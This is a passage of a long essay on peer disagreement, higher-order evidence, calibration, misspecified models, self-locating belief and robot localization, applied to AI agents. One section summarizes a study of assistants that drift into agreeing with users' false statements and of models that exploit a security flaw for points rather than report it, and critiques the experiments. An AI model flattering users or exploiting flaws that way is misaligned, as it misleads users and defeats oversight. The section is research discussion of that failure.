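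Kelly doesn't think that a person who has read the evidence correctly can ignore everyone else. In one of his examples, a mathematician proves an important conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each independently declares it unsound. Kelly argues that she should become less confident even though the proof is correct, because she isn't in a position to be certain that the others made the mistake. As more peers independently give their verdicts, those verdicts count for more and the original evidence for less. (The independence matters as much here as it did for the jury theorem.)

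Christensen replied in 2011 that conciliation only prescribes the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. The two peers who settled on 80% responded correctly to the disagreement but badly to everything else, so their belief is still unreasonable. It is still puzzling how one of the pair who both ended at 50% could be more reasonable than the other, since they appear to have the same evidence and the same belief.

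His solution is that evidence of a particular person's error has special significance for that person. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that impairs people's algebra without their noticing. If there is a 50% chance that he took the real pill, he should be much less confident than usual of his answer to an algebra problem. That chance gives an onlooker who solves the same problem no reason to doubt her own answer. Similarly, the peer who read the evidence correctly can check her reasoning against the other's opinion but not against her own. She should move to 50%, while a third person who saw the evidence and both opinions should stop somewhere below that.

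He also argues that to take disagreement seriously, people have to set their original reasoning at least partly aside rather than simply weigh it against their doubts. Given the total on the bill, arithmetic makes $43 certain, so if a diner who had calculated correctly gave that reasoning its full weight, no number of dissenting friends could change his mind.

The dispute makes little difference to James. Kelly is mainly discussing peers who have compared notes, and he accepts that someone who doesn't know how another person reached an opinion can reasonably treat the two opinions even-handedly until he learns more. James has seen only headlights, so on either view he has no reason to favour his own opinion over that of an equally reliable driver. The views would differ if he could ask for reasons and a driver gave one that he judged to be bad. Kelly would let him discount that driver if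 the reason really was bad, whereas Christensen would require grounds independent of the dispute. Kelly's condition is hard to build into an agent, because an agent that had misjudged the reason would also believe it had met the condition.

### When the other answer looks absurd

Suppose the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen, Elga and Kelly agree that the diner can more or less dismiss this answer, but they explain it differently. Kelly thinks the first-order evidence is so strong that it overwhelms the friend's opinion. In his 2007 paper, Christensen points out that the diner has made a common-sense check that a share can't exceed the total. This check is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and the diner has no reason to think the friend has made it. Independence therefore allows him to discount the friend's answer, since he does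 so based on the kind of reasoning each of them used.

Elga thinks the diner should consider in advance how likely he is to be right if he finds his friend's answer insane. Normally, he would very likely be right. But if each found the other's answer insane, and each had backed down in about half of such disputes before, they would again be equally likely to be right. James finds the oncoming drivers absurd, and they presumably think the same of him.

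Christensen offers another explanation for a case in which neither answer is absurd. This time the diner works out the bill on paper, checks it, and repeats it several ways on a calculator, always getting $43. The friend, who appears to have been just as careful, says $45. An ordinary slip is now unlikely, so the diner has to consider stranger possibilities, such as that one of them is joking, lying, drunk or having a psychotic episode. He can rule out most of these for himself, because he knows that he is sincere, feels alert and has no memory of taking drugs, but he can't be nearly as sure about his friend. Christensen follows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in calling this advantage personal information.

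Personal information hardly helps in the original case, where both diners did the arithmetic in their heads. By far the most likely explanation is that one of them made a mistake without noticing, which can happen even to someone who feels alert. Missing an exit is also an ordinary mistake. James may be certain that he is sober and sincere, but that gives him little reason to trust his judgment over the other drivers' unless he has also checked it in several independent ways.

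Even a careful checker quickly loses the advantage as more people disagree. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each friend has a 1 in 100 chance of joking or being impaired, and the diner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an impairment he can't detect. If these are the only explanations and the friends are independent, the odds are roughly as follows.

| Friends who all say $45 | Chance that all of them are joking or impaired | Odds that the diner is the one at fault |
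|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | Even |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 |

The table overstates the chance that the diner is right, since three joking friends would also have to choose the same wrong number. It would understate that chance if the friends had planned the joke together, because one plan would explain all their answers. In the 2007 paper, Christensen considers someone who usually calculates accurately but learns that 17 arithmetic whizzes all reject his answer. Christensen argues that he would be grossly irrational to remain just as confident, even if he happened to be right.

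Many disagreements with a single observer can instead be evidence that the observer is unreliable. Christensen compares people to almanacs, of which 99% are correct 98% of the time, and the remaining 1%, perhaps made by the Acme company, are correct 1% of the time. The owner of one almanac has excellent reason to think it is a good one. Suppose that each entry answers a yes-or-no question and that errors are independent. When a stranger's almanac contradicts the owner's on one entry, the chance that the owner's is right falls from 98% to 60%. In Christensen's example, the almanacs go on to disagree on 17 entries in a row, but three are enough to make it over 99% likely that the stranger has an Acme. The owner can then trust his own almanac again, even on the first entry.

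This works only because the owner was already sure that his own almanac wasn't an Acme. Without that assurance, each contradiction would count against both books equally. Likewise, an AI agent that sees another agent break one rule after another needs independent evidence, such as recent test results, that it is sound itself before it can conclude that the other is faulty. If several unconnected agents behaved the same way as the other agent, it should start to doubt those results.

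### Whether an AI has the same advantage

Christensen's explanation depends on the fact that most conditions that distort people's reasoning also give some sign of trouble, such as dizziness or a memory of taking drugs. AI systems may not get such signs. A car with an outdated map can run as smoothly as one with a current map, and a false note in an agent's memory looks the same as a true one. Sincerity is also less straightforward for an agent than for a person, who generally knows whether he is joking, because the agent may be acting on text that somebody else placed in its files.

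An AI can have substitutes for personal information, such as self-tests, fault logs and records of when its data last changed. These give it an advantage only over observers who haven't passed similar checks. They also have to cover the right fault, since a test that shows a camera works doesn't show whether the map is current.

An agent has even less of an advantage over copies of itself, which share its trained flaws. If two copies disagree, the likely causes are different inputs, different instructions, or chance variation in how they generate answers. They can compare their inputs, which is usually easier than deciding which is the better reasoner.

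Kelly briefly considers whether a machine could be a peer. He imagines building a weather machine that enters a certain state before rain and is right 70% of the time, about as often as he and his peers are. He sees no relevant difference between the machine's state and a peer's opinion as evidence. He argues that if the Equal Weight View lets opinions override other evidence, it has to treat the two differently for no good reason. He thinks it would be somewhat desperate for the view's defenders to call the machine a "robot peer", and adds that nobody would say litmus paper believes a liquid is acidic when the paper turns red.

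The formula for the two diners needs only their success rates and independent errors, so an agent could apply it to a person, a language model or a thermometer. Neither party needs to have beliefs, though language models, unlike litmus paper, can state opinions and give reasons for them. Finding the right success rate is difficult, because a model with an excellent record in arithmetic may have a poor one at recognising a police diversion.

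### Whether the view undermines itself

The philosopher Brian Weatherson observes that the Equal Weight View is itself a philosophical position that many capable philosophers reject, so by its own standard its supporters should become less confident in it. Christensen (2013) illustrates this with an example in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*. Connie is 99% confident that people should conciliate, meaning that they should move towards peers who disagree. Steadman, whom she considers her equal, is just as confident that they should hold firm. Connie conciliates and drops to about 50%. But she now thinks it as likely as not that she should have stayed at 99%, so she splits the difference between the two recommendations and rises to about 75%. Since she is now more confident in conciliating, she gives the 50% recommendation more weight and drops to about 62%.

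Another philosopher, Matt Weiner, worked out that the adjustments eventually settle at around two-thirds. Christensen still finds the procedure odd, because the more confident Connie is that conciliation is correct, the more she has to lower that confidence.

Elga raised the more serious problem that the rule seems to give contradictory advice. Suppose an agent follows the rule and compromises with its peers about which side of the road is correct. Its peers then persuade it to doubt the rule. If it keeps the compromise, it is acting on a rule it no longer trusts, but if it abandons the compromise, it breaks the rule. Elga concluded that a consistent rule must exempt itself. People should compromise about almost everything, but remain certain that the rule is the right way to respond to disagreement.

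Christensen replies that a philosopher's reasoning about disagreement is at least as fallible as the rest of his philosophy, so he has no basis for being certain about that one subject. Christensen also thinks the charge of contradiction applies too widely. Suppose someone thinks about a complex question for ten minutes, then learns that many people, most of them smarter, have thought about it for much longer and independently reached the opposite answer. It is hard to deny that this person should become less confident, but a rule requiring this could also require people to doubt the rule itself, so the same argument would refute it too.

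Bryan Frances suggests following a conciliatory rule as a rule of thumb, while suspending judgement on whether it is exactly true. Christensen objects that this still requires confidence that the rule is close to the truth, which its opponents also deny. Christensen's own defence starts from the idea that there is more than one kind of rational ideal. He had already accepted in 2007 that even the best response to disagreement often involves some imperfection in rationality.

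The developer of an AI agent could adopt something like Elga's exception by fixing the rule in software the agent can't change. Other agents then couldn't argue the agent out of doubting itself. But if the developer had set the rule badly, for example by having the agent treat every member of a cartel as an independent peer, the agent couldn't drop the rule on its own.

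## How an agent can correct for its own unreliability

An agent can have reason to doubt itself even when nobody disagrees with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She correctly calculates that she does, from gauge readings and maps that strongly support this answer. Then she notices that she is high enough for the thin air to cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing this kind of calculation at her altitude get it right only half the time.

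Aisha's altitude is higher-order evidence, like the pill in Christensen's drug trial, because it bears on her reasoning and not on how much fuel is in the tank. This differs from ordinary evidence that appearances are misleading. Learning that a red light is shining on a wall weakens the case for thinking the wall is red, but it wouldn't trouble someone who had decided the wall wasn't red. Hypoxia from the altitude would cast doubt on Aisha's answer, whatever it was.

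Under Independence, the pilot can't use her fuel calculation as evidence that the calculation is reliable. She therefore can't argue that she must be immune to hypoxia because she concluded that she has enough fuel and the gauges show that she does.

### Roush's rule

If Aisha should be less confident, she needs to know by how much. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, gives a rule that she first derived in 2009. It starts from a statement of the agent's reliability:

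PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

Here q is a claim, such as "this seller is breaking the rule", and P(q) is the agent's confidence in it. The vertical bar means "given that", and PR is an objective probability, which in practice an agent has to estimate from how often such claims turn out to be true. The whole line means that when the agent has confidence x in q, the probability that q is true is y. Plotting y for every value of x gives the agent's calibration curve. The rule is then

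new P(q) = old P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

In other words, an agent that learns both its confidence and its reliability at that confidence should move from x to y.

Suppose an agent that monitors a marketplace is 95% sure that a seller is breaking a rule. Its operator finds that only 60% of the past flags it raised at that confidence were correct. The agent should lower its confidence to 60%, which raises the chance that the seller is innocent from 5% to 40%. If its instructions were to report anyone it was at least 90% sure about, it should no longer report this seller.

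The rule treats the agent's confidence like an instrument reading. Someone whose thermometer always reads two degrees too high subtracts two degrees, whatever the cause. Roush derives the rule from three assumptions: the agent's confidence should obey the laws of probability, it should match what the agent takes the objective probability to be, and the agent should update by Bayes' rule. The second assumption generalises the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which someone who knows only that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should be 60% confident of heads.

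The original evidence still matters because it determines x, and so which point on the curve applies. People tend to be overconfident when their confidence is high and underconfident when it is low, so a correction based on the average of all their judgements could be wrong for any particular one. The rule can also raise confidence, since an agent that is right 90% of the time when it feels 70% sure should move up to 90%.

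A 60% accuracy rate doesn't show whether an agent's mistakes are related. If they are unrelated, a hundred flags will include about 60 real violations. But if all hundred depend on a single belief about where the agent is, nearly all will be right or nearly all will be wrong. James may have an excellent record of spotting lone wrong-way drivers, but he needs to know how often he was right when everyone seemed to be going the wrong way. Few agents will have been in that position often enough to know.

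### When the track record is uncertain

Even for ordinary judgements, nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own calibration curve. Roush's 2017 paper therefore extends the rule to uncertain records by taking a weighted average:

new confidence = (chance of being reliable × original confidence) + (chance of being off × probability of q if off)

"Reliable" means the agent's confidence matches the objective probability, and "off" means it doesn't. In Roush's version of the hypoxia case, the pilot is 99% sure she has enough fuel, and half of all pilots at her altitude have hypoxia. If she is off, she has no idea how far or in which direction, so the probabilities she considers possible average 50%. Her new confidence is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 74.5%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

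| Original confidence | Chance of being reliable | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 79% |
| 99% | 50% | 74.5% |
| 99% | 30% | 65% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | Any | 50% |

Both cases use the figure of one half, but Aisha's confidence should fall further, to about 50%. Her figure is the share of pilots who get the answer right, while Roush's is the share who have hypoxia, some of whom will still get the answer right. An agent that receives a warning about its reliability has to know whether the figure is a rate of correct answers or a rate of impairment.

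The last term in the formula represents what the agent knows about q apart from its own judgement. Roush uses it to explain why the diner can dismiss an absurd answer about the bill. Such an answer is so improbable that the friend's confidence in it barely changes its probability.

The last term matters a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is 95% sure a driver is on the wrong side, but there is a 50% chance that its judgment is off. If it sets the last term to 50% because it has "no idea", its confidence falls to 72.5%, and it still thinks the driver is probably guilty. But if only one driver in a thousand is ever on the wrong side, 0.1% is a better figure. Its confidence then falls to about 48%, so it should think the driver is slightly more likely to be innocent.

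### When the fault affects the check

To correct for hypoxia, Aisha has to read an altimeter and remember a statistic, and hypoxia could impair either ability. An AI agent that keeps its error record in the same memory as its other notes may misread that record too. If it grades its own past flags, it will probably mark most of them correct.

An agent can't doubt all of its reasoning at once, because it would also have to doubt the reasoning that led to the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers conclude from this that total self-doubt is impossible, which leaves it unclear what to do about doubts that are very broad but not total. In practice, the agent needs a check that is simpler than the task and less exposed to the same fault. A pilot who suspects she is short of oxygen can measure her blood oxygen with a finger oximeter, since reading a number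 is easier than calculating fuel consumption. For an AI, the equivalent might be a record that somebody else grades and stores.

Kelly's objection that the Equal Weight View discards the original evidence also applies to some calibration rules. In an example from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, Anton and Ana study the same evidence. Anton reads it correctly and concludes q, while Ana misreads it and concludes the opposite. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. A simple calibration rule would make each of them 60% confident in their own conclusion. Sliwa and Horowitz think this gives Anton too little credit, so they propose that both should be 60% confident in q, the conclusion the evidence favours.

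Roush replies in *Epistemic Self-Doubt* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that Ana can't follow this advice because she doesn't know that she misread the evidence. Kelly's view is hard to build into an agent for the same reason.

### Believing oneself an anti-expert

A more extreme kind of self-doubt leads to a contradiction. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defines an anti-expert about a claim as someone who either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. Suppose James becomes convinced that he is an anti-expert about whether he is on the correct side. His beliefs then conflict whether or not he thinks he is on the correct side. If he believes that he is, and knows that he believes it, his being an anti-expert implies that he is on the wrong side. If he doesn't believe it, his being an anti-expert implies that he is on the correct side.

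Andy Egan and Adam Elga extend this result to degrees of confidence and to people who know their own beliefs well but imperfectly. An agent that is 99% sure of a claim, and knows this, can't consistently think there is a 5% chance that it is highly confident and wrong, since it puts the chance of being wrong at only 1%. Likewise, the marketplace agent would contradict itself if it submitted a hundred reports with 95% confidence in each and a note estimating that 40 were mistaken.

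Egan and Elga conclude that people with evidence of their own anti-expertise should change the belief and decide that they used to be anti-experts. Roush objects that a fault in people's past selves gives them no reason to revise what they think now. They have such a reason only if they consider it at least possible that they are still unreliable.

Roush's rule allows for this possibility because it keeps the agent's confidence separate from the objective probability. If the agent is even slightly uncertain about its confidence or its record, it can consistently suspect a large gap between the two until it corrects for that gap. All three philosophers would want James to change his mind about the road rather than keep driving while believing he is hopeless at judging which side he is on.

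### Holding a belief while doubting its support

Some philosophers think Aisha should remain confident that she has enough fuel while also thinking that her evidence may well not support this. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia, by analogy with akrasia in ethics, which means acting against one's own better judgement.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues for allowing it. Suppose the gauge readings logically guarantee that there is enough fuel. They still guarantee it after Aisha learns about the altitude. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees, and also requires Aisha to suspend judgement, then it requires her to break one of its own rules. Adding an exception for hypoxia wouldn't solve the problem, because she might have reason to doubt that she had applied the exception correctly. A master rule covering every situation would be too complicated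 for anyone to grasp. If that rule were immune to doubt, Lasonen-Aarnio sees no reason why the original one couldn't be immune as well.

Horowitz argues that akrasia leads to absurd conclusions. If Aisha thinks she has reached a true belief that her evidence doesn't support, she has to put it down to luck. If hypoxia caused the belief, she should be glad she had hypoxia. If she reasoned this way on many flights, she could count each belief as a success and conclude from her excellent record that thin air had never affected her. The self-driving car built its record in the same way, by logging every oncoming vehicle as a correct detection.

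The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In another example, Chloe looks at a clock with no markings, whose minute hand is at 20 past. She can't distinguish neighbouring minutes perfectly, so she should be most confident in 20 and somewhat less confident in 19 and 21. But if the hand is really at 19 or 21, she should be less confident in 20 than she is. She can tell, then, that her confidence in 20 may be too high but can't be too low, but she should still keep it where it is. Horowitz accepts this kind of akrasia, and the rule she proposed with Sliwa permits some of it. A principle from Kevin Dorst also permits some, because it lets people treat rational opinion as a kind of expert while they are unsure what that opinion is. The two sides still disagree about whether Aisha's situation is enough like Chloe's.

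Lasonen-Aarnio grants that if Aisha stays confident, she shows a disposition that will serve her badly over time. Miriam Schoenfield similarly distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who has to leave at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at ten. The developer of an AI agent is planning for a system that will sometimes be faulty, without knowing when. That is a good reason to have the agent lower its confidence when it receives a credible warning, even if Lasonen-Aarnio is right about what Aisha's evidence supports.

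### How a wrong model can sustain itself

All of these corrections assume that the agent has some sign of trouble. It may never get one if its model is misspecified, meaning that the true explanation is not among those it considers. Suppose the car on the motorway had the same priors, but without the row for own error. After ten oncoming vehicles, it would be practically certain that a misplaced sign had misled the other drivers, even if it had missed an exit itself and had applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step. The passenger's phone couldn't raise the probability of own error either, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

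Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such learning can end up. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent acts in the way that is best given its beliefs, and it believes only the models that best fit the data its actions produce. The two economists measure fit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

misfit of a model = average of ln(true probability of what happened ÷ probability the model gave it)

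A model's misfit is an average over the outcomes of the agent's own actions. It is zero only if the model gives exactly the right probabilities for all those outcomes. As data accumulate, Bayes' rule shifts the agent's belief towards whichever model has the least misfit, even if that model is badly wrong. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles into an equilibrium of this kind.

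One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so her comments have no effect. But poor performances tend to be followed by better ones, and good performances by worse ones, because extreme results are unusual. The instructor doesn't consider this effect, called regression to the mean, and attributes every change to her comments.

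If she criticises all below-average performances and praises the rest, criticism will seem to improve the next score by about 0.8 standard deviations, and praise will seem to lower it by the same amount. She therefore starts to criticise some good performances too. If she now praises only those more than one standard deviation above average, the typical fall after praise grows to about 1.5 standard deviations, so praise looks even more harmful. Only her dislike of criticising good work keeps her from criticising more of it. Her data are accurate, and collecting more in the same way won't help. She would learn the truth if her model had one more parameter, for how much of the first performance carries over to the second.

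An agent can also keep a false belief because it never takes the action that would prove it wrong. An AI that reports every apparent violator, and gets each of them banned, will never see whether they were harmless.

### Epistemic traps in AI

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI systems and argue that some persistent faults, such as flattering and deceiving users, are rational responses to a misspecified model. Their main example is an assistant that can agree with a user's false statement or correct it. If users reward agreement 60% of the time and correction 80% of the time, an accurate learner would choose correction.

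The assistant in the theory assumes that the two success rates must add up to 100%. If it believes that agreement succeeds with probability θ, it has to believe that correction succeeds with probability 1 − θ. Its best-fitting value is

θ = (share of the time it agrees × 0.6) + (share of the time it corrects × 0.2)

The 0.2 is how often correction fails. If the assistant agrees four times out of five, θ is 0.52. Agreement then appears slightly better than correction, so the assistant agrees even more, although its corrections succeeded 80% of the time. An assistant that started out correcting most users would have reached the opposite conclusion. Xu and colleagues prove that this kind of learner is certain to end up honest only if correction succeeds more than half the time and agreement less than half. When both usually fail, the learner can switch between them forever.

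The theorems follow from their assumptions, but the experiments are weaker evidence that real models fall into such traps. In the first experiment, six language models chose between agreeing and correcting over 50 rounds, with the latest ten rounds in their context. As predicted, they were reliably honest when only honesty was rewarded, varied widely when both options were rewarded, and switched most often when neither was. However, the researchers assumed, but did not measure, that the models confused approval with agreement. A much simpler strategy, repeating whatever was just rewarded and switching after a failure, would produce a similar pattern.

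The second experiment gave models 10 points for honestly reporting a security flaw. Exploiting the flaw earned them 100 points if they got away with it and lost them 100 if they were caught, so exploiting had the higher expected score only when the risk of being caught was below 45%. "Overconfident" agents kept exploiting the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught. But they had been told that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The result shows that the models followed their instructions, and gives little reason to think that they would have persisted in this mistake without them.

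Xu and colleagues recommend designing AI systems so that they can't form the beliefs that would make unsafe actions seem worthwhile. They suggest, for example, a risk-assessing component that can't report a risk below a set minimum. This approach might suit a narrow danger that developers understand well, but it is itself a deliberate misspecification. An agent that couldn't believe most sellers were colluding would never recognise a cartel, and one that couldn't believe it was lost would make the same mistake as James.

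Considering more explanations is safer when nobody knows in advance which one will be true, though no list will be complete. Roush's rule can help even when the agent's list leaves out the right explanation. If someone else checks the agent's flags and finds that only 60% are correct, the agent can lower its confidence before anyone knows why the others were wrong.

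## Mistakes about where, when and in what situation the agent is

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, and the trail got thicker with every lap, but he never caught up with anybody. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

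Perry had correctly believed all along that a shopper with a torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He argues that no description of himself could replace the word "I" in explaining why he stopped. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, for example, he would have checked his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

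James makes the same mistake on the motorway. He correctly believes the radio's report that somebody is driving the wrong way, just as the drunk driver in Nebraska was right that somebody was on the wrong side. Each man needed to realize that he was that driver more than he needed information about the road.

### Beliefs that locate the believer

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. A full description of the world can leave these questions open. Perry gives two more examples. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits in his office at noon, and gets up only when he realises that it is starting now. The author of a hiking guide to a wilderness is lost there because he can't tell which of three lakes he is standing beside. Two lost campers could agree with every sentence in his guidebook and still disagree about where they were.

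The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this kind of ignorance to having a complete map and not knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. Location here includes who you are. Perry knew which shop he was in, but he had to discover that he was a messy shopper. In another of his examples, two hikers both believe that a bear is attacking the first of them. The first curls up and the second runs for help, because only the first believes that he is the one being attacked. Similarly, if an operator told every car in a fleet that car 17 was on the wrong side of the road, only car 17 should pull over, and it could do so only if it knew its own number.

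Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that every belief ascribes a property to oneself. Many philosophers had held that to believe something is to accept a proposition, which Lewis takes to be a set of possible worlds, or complete ways that things might be. On Lewis's account, someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Either everybody in a world has that property or nobody does, so it matches a proposition, the set of worlds where the glue dissolves in acetone. But no proposition matches the property of making a mess with a torn sack, because some people in Perry's world have it and others don't.

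Lewis illustrates the difference with two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and therefore know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something other than a proposition, because he already knew every true one.

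Facts about the world can still help when an agent combines them with what it perceives. Lewis discusses another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory and is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography without recognising himself. But if his reading convinces him that exactly one person is in a situation like the one he sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on floor six, he can work out who and where he is. Similarly, it could help James to hear on the radio that the wrong-way driver is in a red van approaching a particular bridge, if he can see that bridge from his own red van.

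### Dividing confidence between indistinguishable situations

Sometimes an agent can't observe anything that distinguishes it from another agent. In the main example in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate is reading the same message and having exactly the same experiences. The force will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender within ten minutes.

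Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be the duplicate as to be Dr. Evil. Both of them remember growing up as Dr. Evil, so he can't use that memory to tell which one he is. If he also thinks that destroying the Earth isn't worth the risk of torture, he should surrender.

The general principle, which Elga calls Indifference, is that similar situations deserve equal confidence. Two situations are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them couldn't tell them apart. Elga argues for this with a simpler case. A man called Al goes to sleep, knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they will duplicate him, and both men will wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes:

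1. He should be 10% confident of heads, because he knows the coin's chance and has learned nothing about how it landed.
2. If he found out that he was Al, he should still be 10% confident of heads, because the researchers duplicate him either way.
3. If he found out only that either the coin landed heads and he was Al, or it landed tails and he was the duplicate, he should still be 10% confident of heads.

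The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one man wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. The man who wakes knows that one of these two things happened, which is exactly the condition in the third claim. But he has neither gained nor lost information about the toss since the night before, so Elga thinks he should still be 10% confident of heads.

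The second and third claims together imply that "tails and I am Al" and "tails and I am the duplicate" are equally likely. Tails has a probability of 90%, so each gets 45%. By the second claim, "heads and I am Al" is one-ninth as likely as "tails and I am Al", so it gets 5%. That leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate".

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |
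| Total | 50% | 50% |

The coin has no bearing on who he is, so he should also be evenly split when there is no coin.

The principle applies only to situations within a single possible world, so it doesn't support every sceptical fantasy. A person can imagine being a brain in a vat with exactly his current experiences, but Elga thinks it would be absurd to consider this as likely as ordinary life. A world containing such a brain is a different possible world, which he can consider very improbable. Dr. Evil can't dismiss the duplicate this way because he knows it exists.

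Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that the Indifference principle conflicts with standard probability theory. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and numbers them, with the original as number 0. Indifference implies that every number is equally likely to be hers. If each had even a tiny positive probability, the total would exceed 100%, so each must have a probability of zero. But then the total is zero, when it should be 100% because she is certain to have one of the numbers. Weatherson finds the rule that the probabilities must add up to 100% more plausible than Indifference, though he accepts that the argument isn't conclusive.

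No developer can run infinitely many copies of an AI, so the case of Morgan has little practical importance. Weatherson's other objection, that such principles confuse uncertainty with risk, is harder to dismiss. A gambler betting on a fair coin knows the odds, but someone who has no idea which of two situations he is in may have no grounds for assigning any exact probability, including 50%.

### The kidnapped robot

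Mobile robots have to detect and correct mistakes about their physical location. *Particle Filters in Robotics (Invited Talk)* (2013) describes the hardest version of this task, the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone moves a robot that has correctly worked out its position and gives it no information about the move. Judges at RoboCup, a robot football competition, have done this by picking up robots at random and putting them down elsewhere. According to *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011), recovering is often harder than starting with no information about position, because the robot begins with a belief centred on the wrong place.

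A common technique for keeping track of a robot's position is Monte Carlo localization, in which the robot maintains a large set of guesses, called particles, about where it is on a map. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments*, use it for a small drone that measures the distance to the nearest object in four directions. At each step, the standard method works as follows:

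1. The drone shifts every guess by the distance it has just flown, with a little random variation.
2. For each guess, it works out where on the map its four measured distances would end. If they end at walls, the guess gets a high weight, and if they end in open space, it gets a low one.
3. When a few guesses carry most of the weight, the drone draws a new set from the old one, choosing guesses with high weights more often.

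After several rounds, almost all the guesses cluster around one place. If someone then carries the drone across the room, there may be no guess near its new position, so the drone has no correct guess to copy. It then has much the same problem as an agent that assigns the truth a prior probability of zero.

The simplest remedy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, is to add randomly placed guesses at every step. If one lands near the drone's true position, it fits the measurements well, gets a high weight and multiplies. But when the drone isn't lost, the random guesses only make its estimate less precise.

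The adaptive version adds random guesses only when the drone has reason to think it is lost. It measures how well its guesses fit the sensor readings on average, and keeps two running averages of this fit. Each follows the same formula:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × latest fit

The number α is large for the recent average, which therefore changes quickly, and small for the long-run average. The share of guesses that the drone replaces with random ones is then

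random share = 1 − (recent average ÷ long-run average)

The share is zero if the recent average equals or exceeds the long-run average. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar also set an upper limit on the share. The textbook notes *Monte Carlo Localization* explain why the drone compares two averages instead of reacting to any poor fit. The fit might be poor because the sensors are unusually noisy, or because the drone has just started and its guesses are still spread out.

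Suppose, to use invented numbers, that α is 0.2 for the recent average and 0.01 for the long-run average. The fit has been steady at 0.8 when somebody moves the drone, and it then stays at 0.2 because none of the new guesses lands in the right place. Without an upper limit, the random share would change like this:

| Steps since the move | Recent average | Long-run average | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|
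| 1 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 70% |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 29% |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2% |

The drone soon suspects that it is lost, but if it doesn't find its position, it eventually stops suspecting because both averages have settled at the poor fit. In a small room, one of the random guesses would probably have landed close enough long before then. A drone that is wrong about its position from the start may never suspect that it is lost, since both averages begin at the first fit it measures and there is no fall to detect.

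The fit also gets worse when somebody walks in front of a sensor, so the drone begins each step by discarding any reading that doesn't match what the map predicts from its last estimated position. In simulated rooms, this version's average error was around 5 centimetres, while the standard method's error reached 12.3 centimetres when there were moving obstacles.

A badly lost drone judges its readings from the wrong place and may reject all four. It then leaves both averages unchanged and adds no random guesses, so the part of the program that checks whether the drone is lost never receives the evidence. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar report that the drone rarely rejected all four readings at once in their experiments. They suggest that after several such steps in a row, it could temporarily accept every reading within range. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* reports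 a similar problem with a procedure that was reasonable when the robot's belief was correct but "prevents the robot from detecting localization failures".

James dismisses the oncoming cars the same way the lost drone dismisses its readings. He would do better with a rule that once a certain number of drivers seem to be going the wrong way, he has to consider what it would mean if none of them were at fault.

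Another approach is to ignore the old position. The robot in Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026), *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, takes 16 distance measurements and searches the whole map for every position that would explain enough of them. The threshold is 80% of the measurements within about a metre of a wall and 70% further out, where people and other unmapped objects are more likely to be in the way. The robot then uses its record of its own movements to narrow down the candidates over time. Because each search starts afresh, a mistaken position estimate can't cause the robot to discard the readings that would correct it.

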